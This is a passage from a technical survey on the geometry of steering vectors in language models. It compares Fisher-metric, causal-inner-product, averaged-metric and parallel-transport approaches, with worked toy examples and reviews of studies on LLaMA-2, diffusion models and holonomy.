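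Along a direction in which G has variance μ, the regularised step produces only a fraction μ/(μ + α) of the requested change in φ. With α = 0.005, that fraction is 50% where μ is 0.005 and 9% where μ is 0.0005. The regularised path is also no longer straight in φ, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Wang and colleagues bound the error and find that α has to be small compared with the smallest variance that matters, which is hard to achieve in the contexts that need regularising.

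The identity matrix also depends on the coordinates. Wang and colleagues show that with a fixed α, even measuring hidden states in different units changes the direction of the step. They correct for a uniform change of scale by tying α to the typical size of G's entries along its main axes, but stretching one coordinate more than another still changes the direction.

Someone who holds that directions need no metric can fairly say that none of this affects which directions are the same. That seems right as a claim about meaning. In confident contexts, however, the steering step depends mostly on αI, a fixed inner product that comes from the coordinates in which the model happens to store its hidden states.

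## The view that one averaged inner product is enough

If a fixed inner product will largely determine the result in confident contexts anyway, it may be better to choose one deliberately and use it in every context. A researcher could then convert a probe β into a steering vector v once and add the same v everywhere, so the concept would be one direction in the ordinary sense.

The two main candidates for the single inner product are the causal inner product, which Park and colleagues derived in 2024 from the vocabulary alone, and the averaged Fisher metric, which is the mean of G(λ) over a set of real contexts.

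### Training does not fix the angles

Park and colleagues began with the coordinate changes that leave every prediction, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. Such a change can still alter the angle between two concepts, so the loss doesn't determine that angle.

In the royal vocabulary, the readout for gender, queen − king, is (2, 0), and the readout for language, roi − king, is (0, 2), so the two are at right angles. If we replace every unembedding vector (γ1, γ2) with (γ1 + γ2, γ2) and every hidden state (λ1, λ2) with (λ1, λ2 − λ1), every dot product between an unembedding vector and a hidden state stays the same, but the readouts become (2, 0) and (2, 2), which are 45 degrees apart. A change of this kind can put any two non-parallel readouts at any angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees.

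A cosine between two concept vectors therefore describes the model's behaviour only if something other than the loss determines the inner product. Weight decay and the optimiser depend on the coordinates, so training may in practice make some versions of a model more likely than others. But that is no reason to expect Euclidean angles to reflect meaning in the more likely versions.

### Making freely varying concepts orthogonal

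Park and colleagues used semantics to fill this gap. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed, so that every combination of values makes sense. Gender and English-or-French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-or-French and English-or-Russian are not, because a word can't be French and Russian at once.

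Let β_W be the readout for a concept W, meaning the direction shared by the differences within its word pairs. A causal inner product is a positive definite matrix N for which

β_W'Nβ_Z = 0 whenever W and Z are causally separable.

Such a matrix also converts readouts into steering vectors. The vector Nβ_W has a zero dot product with the readout of every concept separable from W and a positive one with β_W. Adding it to a hidden state therefore raises the log-odds of W without changing those of the other concepts. If d − 1 of these concepts have readouts that, together with β_W, span the whole space, only one direction has these properties, so Nβ_W must be the steering vector for W. Park and colleagues call this result the unification of the two kinds of representation.

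Finding N directly would require the readouts of a great many concepts. They avoid this by assuming that, for a word drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary list, learning that it is French gives little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. (In running text this could fail, for example if French texts were disproportionately about men.) The logit changes v_W·γ and v_Z·γ caused by the steering vectors v_W and v_Z are then uncorrelated under a uniform draw, so v_W'Cov(γ)v_Z = 0.

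The estimate follows in a few lines. Take d mutually separable concepts whose readouts form a basis, and fix one of them, W. The readout β_W has a zero dot product with the steering vectors of all the other concepts. By the assumption, so does Cov(γ)v_W. Only one line in the space is perpendicular to those d − 1 vectors, so Cov(γ)v_W and β_W are parallel, and

v_W ∝ Cov(γ)⁻¹β_W

The constant of proportionality may differ for each concept. These d constants form the free diagonal matrix D in the theorem. Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing D and set it to the identity, which gives N = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

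Setting D to the identity is less arbitrary than it sounds, because no other choice lets a researcher compute N without first knowing the basis. For the d basis concepts, D changes only the length of each steering vector, although it also changes the direction for a concept that mixes several of them. The assumption that the basis exists is harder to check. LLaMA-2-7B, the model they studied, has 4,096 dimensions, so the theorem requires 4,096 mutually separable concepts, and nobody has a list of them.

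### Tests on LLaMA-2

They tested 27 concepts: 22 from a standard set of word analogies, four pairs of languages, and one that contrasts common words with rarer synonyms. For each concept they averaged the differences between paired words, leaving out one pair, then measured how far that pair's difference lay along the average. In 26 of the 27 concepts, the pairs lined up with the average much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

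Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under Cov(γ)⁻¹. The exceptions were mostly sensible, since the ten verb concepts overlapped with each other, as did the four language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with the language pairs apart from French–Spanish, perhaps because the two languages have similar rules for capital letters. The pattern of overlaps is better evidence than the near-zero values, which are weak evidence on their own. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 under the ordinary inner product, so unrelated concepts would look almost orthogonal under many inner products.

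The best evidence comes from steering experiments, which could easily have contradicted the theory. Park and colleagues used ChatGPT to write contexts that end just before the word "king", then added Cov(γ)⁻¹β for gender to the final hidden state. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" rose steadily, while the log-odds of "King" against "king" hardly changed. The vector for capitalisation had the reverse effect, and the vector for French–Spanish changed neither log-odds much. After "Long live the", adding the gender vector moved "queen" from the fourth most likely next word to the first.

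### The Fisher metric where every token is equally likely

The causal inner product has a simple place in the Fisher geometry. At λ = 0 every token has the same probability, so the Fisher metric becomes the plain covariance over the vocabulary:

G(0) = Cov(γ)

Park and colleagues apply Cov(γ)⁻¹ to readouts. The matching inner product on hidden states is the inverse matrix, Cov(γ), because with v = Cov(γ)⁻¹β for each concept,

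v_W'Cov(γ)v_Z = β_W'Cov(γ)⁻¹β_Z

Their steering vector is therefore G(0)⁻¹β, the minimum-disturbance direction for a context in which the model assigns equal probability to every next token, whether a common word or a word fragment.

Predictions on real text are far from uniform. When Picozzi computed the spectra of G for real text, the 512 most likely tokens had 90% of the probability on average, compared with 1% under a uniform prediction over 50,000 tokens. LLaMA-2 rescales its final hidden state to a standard size before the output layer, so no ordinary text can put that state at λ = 0.

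The 2024 result still holds for log-odds, because adding a fixed vector changes them by the same amount in every context. A vector that leaves the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged at λ = 0 therefore leaves them unchanged in every other context. The covariance over the vocabulary is only a way to find that vector. The choice of λ = 0 matters when the aim is to limit the change in the whole prediction, because the uniform covariance gives thousands of rare tokens the same weight as "the".

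In 2026 Park and colleagues gave up their log-odds standard because log-odds can stay the same while probabilities change. For example, "King" can stay a tenth as likely as "king" while their combined probability falls from 66% to 1%.

The 2024 results already contained an example. At the higher steering strengths, the five most likely words after "Long live the" were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". The vector had raised the logits of feminine words in general, and three of the top five words no longer referred to monarchs. A test that compares only "king", "queen" and "King" can't detect this.

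### The best fixed vector for a set of contexts

If we want a fixed vector that disturbs the whole prediction as little as possible in the contexts where it will be used, the averaged Fisher metric Ḡ gives the exact solution to second order in the step size.

Let v be added in every context, with the same change in the probe's reading, β·v = ε. The KL divergence in a context with hidden state λ is about ½v'G(λ)v. Since v doesn't depend on λ, the mean over contexts is

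mean of ½v'G(λ)v = ½v'Ḡv

This is the problem that defines the minimum-disturbance direction, with Ḡ in place of G. If Ḡ is invertible, the solution is

v̄ = εḠ⁻¹β / (β'Ḡ⁻¹β)

To check that nothing does better, consider any other vector with the same reading, v̄ + e, where β·e = 0. Its mean cost is

½v̄'Ḡv̄ + v̄'Ḡe + ½e'Ḡe

The middle term is zero because Ḡv̄ is a multiple of β. The last term is positive unless e is zero. So v̄ is the only fixed vector with the lowest mean cost.

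Averaging the best step from each context, instead of the inner product, gives a different vector. In the five-token vocabulary, the best gender direction tilts 6.6 degrees towards French in the context λ = (−1, 1) and 10.5 degrees towards English in the context λ = (2, 2).

| How the contexts are combined | Tilt of the fixed direction | Mean KL above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Average G, then solve for v | 3.8° towards French | 0 |
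| Average the two best steps for the same reading | 2.0° towards English | 1.0% |
| Average G⁻¹β over the two contexts | 7.8° towards English | 4.1% |

The three methods don't all tilt the same way. The model's predictions are much less certain at (−1, 1), where the variance along gender is 0.430, than at (2, 2), where it is 0.085. A badly chosen step does more damage at (−1, 1), so averaging G gives that context more weight. Averaging the best steps weights the two contexts equally. Averaging G⁻¹β gives most weight to (2, 2), where G is small and its inverse is large.

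The differences in cost are small here because the vocabulary is nearly symmetric, but they could be much larger in a real model. The third method is an easy mistake to make because a steering program computes G⁻¹β at each prompt.

One could reasonably minimize the disturbance in the worst context instead of the mean disturbance. The vector that does this is also the best vector for a weighted average of the G's, with all the weight on the contexts it disturbs most. Choosing a fixed inner product therefore largely means deciding how much each context should count.

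### What a shared vector costs in one context

A vector that is best on average is usually not the best in any particular context. We define its inefficiency in a context as the KL divergence it causes there, divided by the lowest KL divergence that would produce the same change in the probe's reading.

The price has a simple form in coordinates where Ḡ is the identity. Let h₁, …, h_d be the eigenvalues of the context's own metric in those coordinates, and let a_i be the share of β's squared length that lies along the i-th eigenvector. Substituting the fixed step and the best step into ½v'Gv gives

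price = (Σ a_i h_i)(Σ a_i / h_i)

If all the eigenvalues lie between m and M, then (h_i − m)(M − h_i) is never negative, which rearranges to h_i + mM/h_i ≤ m + M. Averaging this with the weights a_i gives X + mMY ≤ m + M, where X and Y are the two sums in the price. The left side is at least 2√(mMXY), so

price = XY ≤ (m + M)² / (4mM) = (κ + 1)² / (4κ), with κ = M/m

This is Kantorovich's inequality, which Picozzi uses to compare a Fisher step with a step along the probe. The change of coordinates extends it to a step based on any fixed inner product.

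The number κ is the condition number of the context's metric relative to the average. It compares the directions in which the context is most and least sensitive relative to the average. Only differences in shape affect κ, so a context that is ten times less sensitive than average in every direction has κ = 1, and using the shared vector there carries no penalty. The penalty factor is at most 1.125 at κ = 2, about 3.0 at κ = 10, and 25.5 at κ = 100. It reaches these limits when β is split equally between the two extreme directions.

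Averaging λ = (1, 1) and λ = (1, −1) in the five-token vocabulary is the mildest example of this. Both variances are 0.430 in each context, but the covariance between gender and language is 0.050 in the first and −0.050 in the second, so the two tilts are equal and opposite. The covariances cancel in the average, and the best fixed direction is exactly (1, 0). In each context κ is 1.26, and the fixed direction is 1.4% worse than the best local one. This is the maximum under the bound for this κ, because (1, 0) lies midway between the two eigenvectors. Using the direction from (1, 1) in the other context would be 5.5% worse than the best step there.

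Real metrics are far less even. Picozzi reports condition numbers between 10⁵ and 10⁷ for G in the model's own coordinates. If κ were as large as 10⁵, the bound would allow a penalty factor of 25,000, which is not reassuring. But κ could be small, because the averaged metric may be lopsided in the same way as each context's metric. The actual penalty also depends on where the probe lies. Finding out whether one inner product is enough therefore requires measuring these quantities, because the algebra doesn't determine them.

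### Which contexts to average over

The averaged metric depends on both the model and the set of contexts. In the five-token example, the tilts cancelled because the contexts leaned equally towards English and French. An average over (1, 1) and (2, 2), which both favour "reine", keeps a tilt of 7.3 degrees towards English. The theorem above gives no guarantee for a vector computed with an average over French novels and then applied to English tax forms.

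It is also tempting to skip the contexts and weight each token by its overall frequency in text. That gives a different matrix. By the law of total covariance,

covariance under the average prediction = Ḡ + covariance of φ(λ) across contexts

where φ(λ) is the average unembedding vector in each context. The extra term counts differences between contexts as if they were uncertainty within one. For λ = (1, 1) and (1, −1), the pooled variance along language is 0.905, but the averaged metric gives 0.430. More than half of the pooled variance comes from one context favouring French and the other English. A steering step in either context never meets that part, because the text has already settled which language is more likely.

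A more practical benefit of averaging is that it adds variance in directions where a single context has almost none. For example, where only "father" and "uncle" are plausible, a step can change a gender probe's reading without changing the prediction. The per-context problem is then meaningless, because the smallest step that satisfies the probe, as measured in that context, has no observable effect. Adding a second context that allows "father" and "mother" supplies the missing variance. In general, v'Ḡv is zero only if v'G(λ)v is zero in every context, so a step has zero size under the average only when it has no effect, to second order, in any of them.

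Covering thousands of directions takes many varied contexts, though. Picozzi found that the second through eightieth eigenvalues of G at the output fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank, so only a few dozen directions have a substantial effect in a single context. An average over a handful of contexts still needs a regularising term αI, and the model's arbitrary coordinates still determine the step in the directions that none of those contexts covers.

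### An average over possible continuations

Entesari and colleagues use an averaged metric to steer a model towards better answers to a given prompt. They add a separate steering vector at each position of the response, just before the output layer, and adjust the vectors over several rounds to raise a reward. In most of their experiments, the reward is a score from another network trained to predict which answers people prefer. To discourage large changes in the predictions, they add a penalty of ½u'Ḡu at each position, where u is that position's steering vector and Ḡ is the averaged metric.

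The metric at the fiftieth position depends on the first 49 words, which the model has not yet written when steering begins. The researchers therefore sample complete responses from the unsteered model, 16 per prompt for the smaller models, and average G over the sampled beginnings at each position. They compute this average once and reuse it in every later round. They don't need to store it as a matrix, because they can multiply each G by u separately and average the results.

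They also prove that, for small steering vectors, the gradient of this penalty matches the gradient of the KL divergence for the whole response, up to second-order terms in the size of the vectors. The result covers the effect of an early change on everything written afterwards. The proof depends on a bound on how fast G can change as steering moves the hidden state.

They compared penalties on 100 prompts with LFM2.5-1.2B, a small language model. They summed KL over the positions of the unsteered model's responses, which were up to 512 tokens long.

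| Penalty | Reward | Total length of the steering vectors | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged Fisher metric | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| None | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Squared Euclidean length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |

Penalising with the averaged metric gave a higher reward than using no penalty, and less than a third of the KL divergence. Some of that reduction comes from shorter vectors. If KL grew with the square of the length, shrinking the unpenalised vectors from 475 to 340 would reduce it to about 83. The measured value was 47.5, so the penalty probably also turned the vectors towards less disruptive directions. This estimate is rough because steps of this size are much too large for the quadratic formula to be accurate.

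The table's comparison with the Euclidean penalty shows much less, and it doesn't establish which inner product gives the better trade-off. The Euclidean penalty was so strong that the model barely changed, and the reward was lower than the 8.89 that the researchers got by sampling 256 unsteered responses and keeping the best. A weaker penalty would have allowed more steering, but its reward at a KL of 47.5 is unknown.

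A separate comparison on 500 prompts tested more directly whether a fixed average is enough, and keeping the metric up to date didn't help. The metric computed once from unsteered responses gave a reward of 9.26. Recomputing the average over the beginnings of steered responses gave 9.06, and also evaluating G at the steered hidden states gave 8.92. The researchers used only one random seed and measured reward rather than KL, so the comparison doesn't show that the fixed metric preserved the predictions equally well.

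Across two tasks and four models, the method had the highest average reward in six of seven cases, counting one tie with the best of many unsteered samples. However, each averaged metric covers only one position in the response to one prompt. The results are good evidence that one metric can work for many continuations of the same conversation, but they leave open whether one can work across different conversations.

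### A fixed update tested on new prompts

Picozzi tested that more directly, in four models with between 410 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The goals were to make a model prefer true statements to false ones and to make it less sycophantic, meaning less likely to agree with the user regardless of the facts. For each goal, Picozzi averaged the gradient of the log-odds of the preferred answer over four "donor" prompts to get the direction to push in, and used four "reference" prompts to define the behaviour to protect. Together, these gave one vector per goal, which Picozzi added unchanged to the hidden state at the end of eight new prompts.

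The experiment compared three ways of turning the average gradient into a step:

- add the gradient itself, which amounts to using the Euclidean inner product;
- multiply it by the inverse of the Fisher metric averaged over the donor prompts;
- multiply it by the inverse of the Fisher metric averaged over the reference prompts.

Picozzi added the vectors a little before the middle of the network, so the metric was the pullback metric. Picozzi recomputed the gradients and metrics as each vector grew, and scaled the three vectors to change the log-odds on the donor prompts by the same amount, either 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 nats. Picozzi measured the unwanted change as the KL divergence summed along a fixed continuation of each reference prompt.

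Two goals, four models and three levels gave 24 settings. In all 24, the vector based on the reference metric moved the new prompts in the intended direction on average. It also disturbed the reference texts 2.9 to 6.3 times less than the Euclidean vector did. When Picozzi solved for both goals at once, the combined vector improved both on the new prompts in every model, and it again disturbed the reference texts less than its Euclidean counterpart did.

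This is the best evidence for the view so far, because the final vector needs no information about the prompts it is used on. But the effects are small. The weakest was 0.013 nats, which is at most about a quarter of the change on the donor prompts and enough to move an even choice from 50% to 50.3%. Picozzi matched the three methods on the donor prompts but not on the new ones, so a method that disturbed the reference texts more may also have had a larger effect on the new prompts. The new prompts tested only whether the effect transfers. Picozzi measured the disturbance on continuations of the same four reference prompts that defined the metric, which favours the reference metric over the other two. Its advantage might be smaller on four different protected texts.

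The comparison between the two Fisher metrics gives the most information about how G varies. In every setting, the vector based on the donor metric disturbed the reference texts at least 2.1 times as much as the one based on the reference metric. Both methods average a Fisher metric over four prompts in the same model at the same layer. If the metric differed between contexts only in overall size, the two vectors would point the same way and the ratio would be 1.

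The bound on the penalty shows roughly how much the metrics must differ in shape, since a penalty of 2.1 is possible only if κ is at least 6.4. As far as the quadratic approximation holds, some direction is therefore at least 6.4 times as sensitive as another on the reference texts, relative to their sensitivities under the regularised donor metric. Part of that gap may arise because the penalty was measured along whole continuations, whereas Picozzi computed both metrics only at the ends of prompts. But a gap this large in all 24 settings makes it unlikely that an arbitrary set of four prompts would be enough. A fixed inner product seems to work for the kind of text that went into the average, and its advantage shrinks on other kinds of text.

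Results from steering with a fresh metric at every prompt suggest roughly how much is lost by averaging. Across 216 prompts and 16 models, Picozzi recomputed the Fisher step as the hidden state moved and accumulated 11 to 127 times less KL divergence than with Euclidean steps, compared with the factor of 3 to 6 for the shared vector. Picozzi measured the larger reductions at the steered prompt itself and the smaller ones on other texts, so the gap doesn't directly estimate the loss from averaging. Wang and colleagues also compute the metric separately for each context, but they report smaller gains. On two models with 8 billion parameters, their method reduced off-target KL by a median factor of 1.8 to 3.6 against the individual steering methods they compared it with, which overlaps with the range for Picozzi's shared vector.

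## The view that directions must be carried from context to context

A fixed inner product works best on text similar to the text it was estimated from. When two contexts are less similar, researchers may need to change a steering vector found in one before adding it in the other. On this view, they have to compute "the same direction" for each new context.

The case for this view starts with the fact that copying a vector from one context to another can change its effect on predictions. In the royal vocabulary, copying the steps (1, 0) and (1, 1) from λ = (0, 0) to λ = (2, 0) changes both their lengths and the angle between them. Anyone who judges directions by their effect on predictions could fairly deny that the copies are the same two directions.

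Another reason is that a rule needing only a metric could work at any layer that has one. The two flat connections depend on the coordinates λ and φ, which only the output layer has.

### Three rules for moving a vector

The Levi-Civita connection is one rule for carrying vectors from point to point. *Exploration of Balanced Metrics on Symmetric Positive Definite Matrices* (2019) defines it as the only torsion-free connection that preserves the metric. Preserving the metric means that when we carry two vectors along the same path, their lengths and the angle between them stay the same. Torsion-free means that if we take a small step u and then a small step v carried along u, we reach the same point, up to higher-order terms, as if we take v first and then u carried along v. Many connections can preserve the same metric, so this second condition is needed to single one out.

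For softmax predictions the Levi-Civita connection is the average of the two flat connections, a standard result that *Statistical exponential families* (2009) and *Information geometry and asymptotic geodesics on the space of normal distributions* (2019) both give. Let λ(t) be a path between two hidden states, and let dG/dt be the rate at which G changes along it. Copying v in λ means dv/dt = 0. Copying its dual components means that Gv stays constant, so dv/dt = −G⁻¹(dG/dt)v. The average is

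dv/dt = −½ G⁻¹(dG/dt)v

This preserves the metric. If two vectors v and w both obey the equation, the rate of change of v'Gw is −½v'(dG/dt)w + v'(dG/dt)w − ½v'(dG/dt)w, which is zero.

| Rule | Result of moving v from λ_a to λ_b | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Copy v in λ | v | Every logit change |
| Copy the dual components | G(λ_b)⁻¹G(λ_a)v | The change in the average unembedding vector |
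| Levi-Civita transport | Solve the equation above along a path | Lengths and angles |

The vector G(λ_a)v is a probe, and v is its minimum-disturbance direction at λ_a. Copying the dual components means keeping this probe and recomputing the direction at λ_b, as Wang and colleagues do at each context.

When only one dimension matters, G is a single number, and Levi-Civita transport scales a vector by the geometric mean of the other two rules' scaling factors. Suppose we move the gender step (1, 0) from λ = (0, 0) to (2, 0). Copying it in λ leaves it unchanged, copying its dual components multiplies it by 14.2, and Levi-Civita transport multiplies it by 3.76. After Levi-Civita transport, the vector has the same small-step KL divergence as before, but it raises the log-odds of a feminine word by 7.5 instead of 2.

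### Three tokens on a sphere

With more dimensions, the rules also give different directions for the vector. Suppose there are three tokens, father (−1, 0), mother (1, 0) and friend (0, 1), and all three are equally likely in the starting context. The vector (1, 0) raises the logit of "mother" by 1 and lowers that of "father" by 1. We want to move it to a context where "father" has probability 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each.

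If "mother" and "friend" stay equally likely throughout, the straight line in λ, the straight line in φ and the shortest route under the Fisher metric are the same path, so there is no need to choose between them yet. Along this path, the vector splits into two parts that never mix. The first contrasts "father" with the other two tokens, and the second contrasts "mother" with "friend". The variance for the first part falls from 0.222 to 0.160, and for the second from 0.667 to 0.200. Copying in λ leaves both parts unchanged. Copying the dual components multiplies them by the ratios of old to new variance, 1.39 and 3.33. Levi-Civita transport multiplies them by the square roots of those ratios, 1.18 and 1.83.

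| Rule | Vector in the new context | Change in log-odds, mother against father | Rate of change in P(friend) | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy v in λ | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 0.070 | 0.410 |
| Levi-Civita transport | (1.34, −0.49) | 2.68 | 0.050 | 0.667 |
| Copy the dual components | (1.88, −1.46) | 3.75 | 0 | 1.250 |

The last three entries were 2.00, 0 and 0.667 in the starting context, so each rule preserves exactly one of them. The carried vector is 9.6 degrees from the copied vector and 11.8 degrees from the vector with copied dual components, as measured by G.

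We can find the shape of this space by changing variables. If a small step changes the probabilities by dp_i, its squared length under the Fisher metric is Σ (dp_i)²/p_i. If we set x_i = 2√p_i, then dx_i = dp_i/√p_i, so the squared length is the ordinary Euclidean Σ (dx_i)². The x_i are nonnegative and their squares add up to 4, so the predictions form one eighth of a sphere of radius 2. Each of its three corners is a prediction that gives one outcome probability 1.

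*Linguistic Holonomy and Statistical Watermarks* (2026) treats a chain of paraphrases as a path on a sphere and gives the rules for carrying a vector along it. To carry a vector along the shortest route between two points, we apply the smallest rotation that takes the first point to the second. When a vector is carried around a triangle on a sphere of radius 1, it turns by an angle equal to the triangle's area. On a sphere of radius 2, a triangle with the same angles has four times the area, so the vector turns by a quarter of the area. This turning around a closed loop is called holonomy.

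The whole set of predictions has area 2π, so a trip around its edge turns a vector by π/2, or 90 degrees. For example, an arrow that starts at the "father" corner pointing towards "mother" still points straight ahead when it reaches "mother", at a right angle to the edge that leads to "friend". It keeps that right angle along the second edge. On the third edge it points backwards, so it returns to "father" pointing towards "friend".

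Real predictions do not reach the corners, and their distance from them matters a great deal. For example, three contexts might each favour a different token and divide the remaining probability equally between the other two.

| Probability of the favoured token | Turn after a trip through all three contexts |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.4° |
| 0.80 | 19.3° |
| 0.98 | 60.3° |

Copying in λ gives no turn on any of these trips. Copying the dual components gives none either, because the matrices cancel.

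At a probability of 0.8, a vector carried directly from the "father" context to the "mother" context ends up 19.3 degrees from one carried by way of the "friend" context. A researcher could try to avoid choosing a path by multiplying v by the square root of the matrix G(λ_b)⁻¹G(λ_a). This preserves lengths and angles, requires only the two endpoints, and gives the same vector as Levi-Civita transport in the table above. But three such moves through the 0.8 contexts still turn a vector by 6.8 degrees, so moving directly between two contexts and moving through a third can give different vectors.

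### When every path gives the same direction

For Levi-Civita transport to define one global direction, each hidden state needs a vector that agrees with all the others by every path. Mathematicians call this a parallel vector field. A nonzero one exists only if the space locally splits into a flat line and everything else, so that

(length of a step)² = dt² + (length of the rest of the step)²

where t is the position along the line and the second term doesn't depend on t.

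The reasons follow from the two defining properties of the connection. Transport preserves length, so the vectors in the field all have the same length. Because there is no torsion, the field is locally the gradient of some function t, and the surfaces of constant t are perpendicular to it. Moving the whole space along a parallel field changes no distances, so the geometry within those surfaces is the same at every t. Asking only for the same direction and ignoring length doesn't help, because rescaling each vector to length 1 gives a parallel field again.

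A sphere doesn't split in this way, so the three-token space has no global direction under Levi-Civita transport. The same is true of any larger vocabulary if the output layer can produce every distribution over it.

The royal vocabulary does split, because it has four tokens but only two hidden dimensions and so can produce only predictions in which gender and language are independent. With t1 = arcsin(tanh λ1) and t2 = arcsin(tanh λ2), the squared length of a step is dt1² + dt2², and the space is a flat square with sides of length π. The vector cosh λ1 · (1, 0) is parallel, so gender keeps the same direction along every path, and only the vector's length in λ coordinates varies.

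Adding "friend" at (0, 0) makes the space curved again. Curvature is the angle, in radians, that a direction turns when carried around a small loop, divided by the loop's area. On the three-token sphere it is 0.25 everywhere. In the five-token vocabulary it is 0.093 at λ = (1, 1) and zero at λ = (0, 0), where the symmetry of the tokens cancels it.

The alignment condition, which makes one fixed v the best step for a probe everywhere, also splits A in two, so the metric splits and a rescaled v is parallel. (The converse can fail, because for some convex functions A the space splits along a line that bends in λ.) This is awkward for the view that directions must be carried, because carrying a vector gives the same direction as copying it where alignment holds, and usually gives a direction that depends on the path where alignment fails. When the direction depends on the path, there is no single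 direction to find.

### Choosing a path and paying for it

Path dependence would matter less if there were an obvious path between two contexts. Modenbach (2026), in *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling*, argues that any path from one output state to the next passes through many states that the model never produced. The Fisher metric is defined at those states, so a direction can still be carried along the path, but no text connects the result to the model's behavior.

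Modenbach therefore carries vectors only around tiny loops near a single state, using a connection built from the two most likely tokens instead of the Fisher metric. In chess problems given to Qwen2.5-32B, the effect of these loops aligned more with probes for valuable pieces than with probes for pawns. The rank correlation between this alignment and piece value was 0.90 across five piece types. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the model set aside to check the finding, the correlation was −0.90, so support for a general pattern is weak.

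Very confident predictions cause problems even when the path is agreed, because they make G nearly singular and the transport equation contains the inverse of G. In the royal vocabulary, carrying the gender step from λ1 = 0 to λ1 = 10 multiplies it by about 11,000. Copying its dual components instead multiplies it by about 120 million.

The usual repair is to replace G with G + αI. Since αI is the second derivative of α|λ|²/2, we can add that function to A and keep the same transport equation, which then preserves lengths under the repaired metric. With α = 0.005, the factor of 11,000 drops to 14. However, transport hardly changes a vector in directions where αI dominates G, so in the most confident contexts, carrying a direction is almost the same as copying it.

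The cost depends mostly on how often we have to solve a linear system in G. Copying in λ needs no solution, and copying the dual components needs one per context. Levi-Civita transport needs one at every step of the path, plus a pass over the vocabulary to compute

(dG/dt)v = Σ_y P(y | λ) (u·g_y)(v·g_y) g_y, with g_y = γ_y − φ and u = dλ/dt

This computation is feasible at the output layer for a handful of contexts. Earlier in the network, dG/dt also involves second derivatives of the layers between that point and the output, so each step takes much more compute.

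### Carrying edits between images

The best-known use of transport for editing is in image generators. A diffusion model starts from pure noise at timestep T and gradually removes it until it reaches a finished image at timestep 0. In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) edited pictures by changing the noisy image x at one timestep. To find directions for these edits, they computed the Jacobian J from x to the features in the network's narrow middle layer and took the directions in x that change those features most. Some of these directions altered age, species or facial expression.

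They had to inspect each direction by eye to learn what it did, so they wanted to reuse a direction v from one image on another. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert v into a change in the features, u = Jv.
2. Project u onto the space spanned by the main feature directions of the second image (50, for example).
3. Convert the result back into a change to the second noisy image.

Transport on a curved surface normally needs many small projections along a path. Park, Kwon and colleagues used a single projection, assuming that the feature space is Euclidean. In an earlier paper, *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023), the same group also rescaled the projected vector to its original length.

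In a flat space, however, parallel transport doesn't change a vector. The method therefore copies u from one image to the other and discards the part outside the span of the second image's main directions. It uses no path, so it can't test whether paths matter. It is closer to the view that directions need no metric, with the middle layer's features as the coordinates for copying.

At timestep T, the moved directions consistently produced the intended edits. At 0.6T, after some of the noise had been removed, the results were unsatisfactory, and Park, Kwon and colleagues found that the main feature directions of different images had become less similar by then. They give example pictures but no success rate, and they compare moved directions with each image's own directions rather than with unchanged copies of v. The earlier paper had also found that the main directions at T overlap enough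 to be averaged into global ones, and that this averaging becomes difficult at later timesteps. So moving a direction worked at the timestep where a single shared direction was already available.

### Measurements of holonomy in trained networks

Three studies have tested for path dependence inside trained networks. None used Levi-Civita transport under the Fisher metric, and their numbers mean very different things.

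In *Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) studied image classifiers by moving an input image around a small circle of 12 points. For each step, they took a cloud of features from similar images and found the rotation that best aligned the cloud at one point with the cloud at the next. They then multiplied the rotations together. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined rotation mostly measured between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶.

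Those values are too small to interpret. In one network, a loop of zero size gave 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, more than the 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ from real loops. The likely reason is that the published formula uses the same images and the same features for both clouds, so the best rotation is the identity whatever the network does, and the remainder is probably rounding error. Choosing separate neighbours for the two ends raised the measure by as much as 0.22, an increase that Sevetlidis and Pavlidis regard as an artefact. They also report that the measure correlates with robustness to adversarial attacks, but the correlation fell from about 0.8 to between 0.22 and 0.28 once they controlled for accuracy on ordinary images.

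In *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, Javidnia (2026) found much larger values in language models. Javidnia sorted 200,000 hidden states from layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B into 128 clusters and described each cluster by its 32 main directions. For neighbouring clusters, Javidnia fitted a linear map between their coordinates, kept its rotation part, and compared it with the rotation that best lines up the two sets of directions. Multiplying the discrepancies around each of 84 loops gave a mean holonomy of 0.554, where 0 means no turn and a random rotation would give about 1. At 0.554, a vector carried around a loop returns with an average cosine of 0.69 to its starting direction, equivalent to 46 degrees. The mean holonomy was 0.690 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.546 for Gemma 2 2B.

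Part of this comes from maps that the data determine poorly. When Javidnia removed the worst of them, the mean for Llama fell to 0.456, with only 17 loops left. A more basic limitation is that both sets of coordinates describe the same hidden states. If the study had kept all 3,072 dimensions instead of 32, the fitted map and the reference rotation would have been the same and the holonomy would have vanished. The result is good evidence that small local summaries of a layer don't combine into one global summary, but it doesn't show that a steering vector in the full space has to turn.

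Richards (2026), *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, is the most careful of the three and reports a preregistered test in Gemma 2 2B. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to break hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Richards expected more holonomy in planes spanned by two active features than in planes spanned by an active and an inactive feature, since active features should be more meaningful directions.

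At each of 390 hidden states taken after layer 12, Richards carried a pair of vectors around a small loop in each plane and divided their rotation by the area enclosed. The active planes had about 26% less holonomy, the reverse of the prediction. The difference in logarithms was −0.294, with a 95% interval from −0.440 to −0.149.

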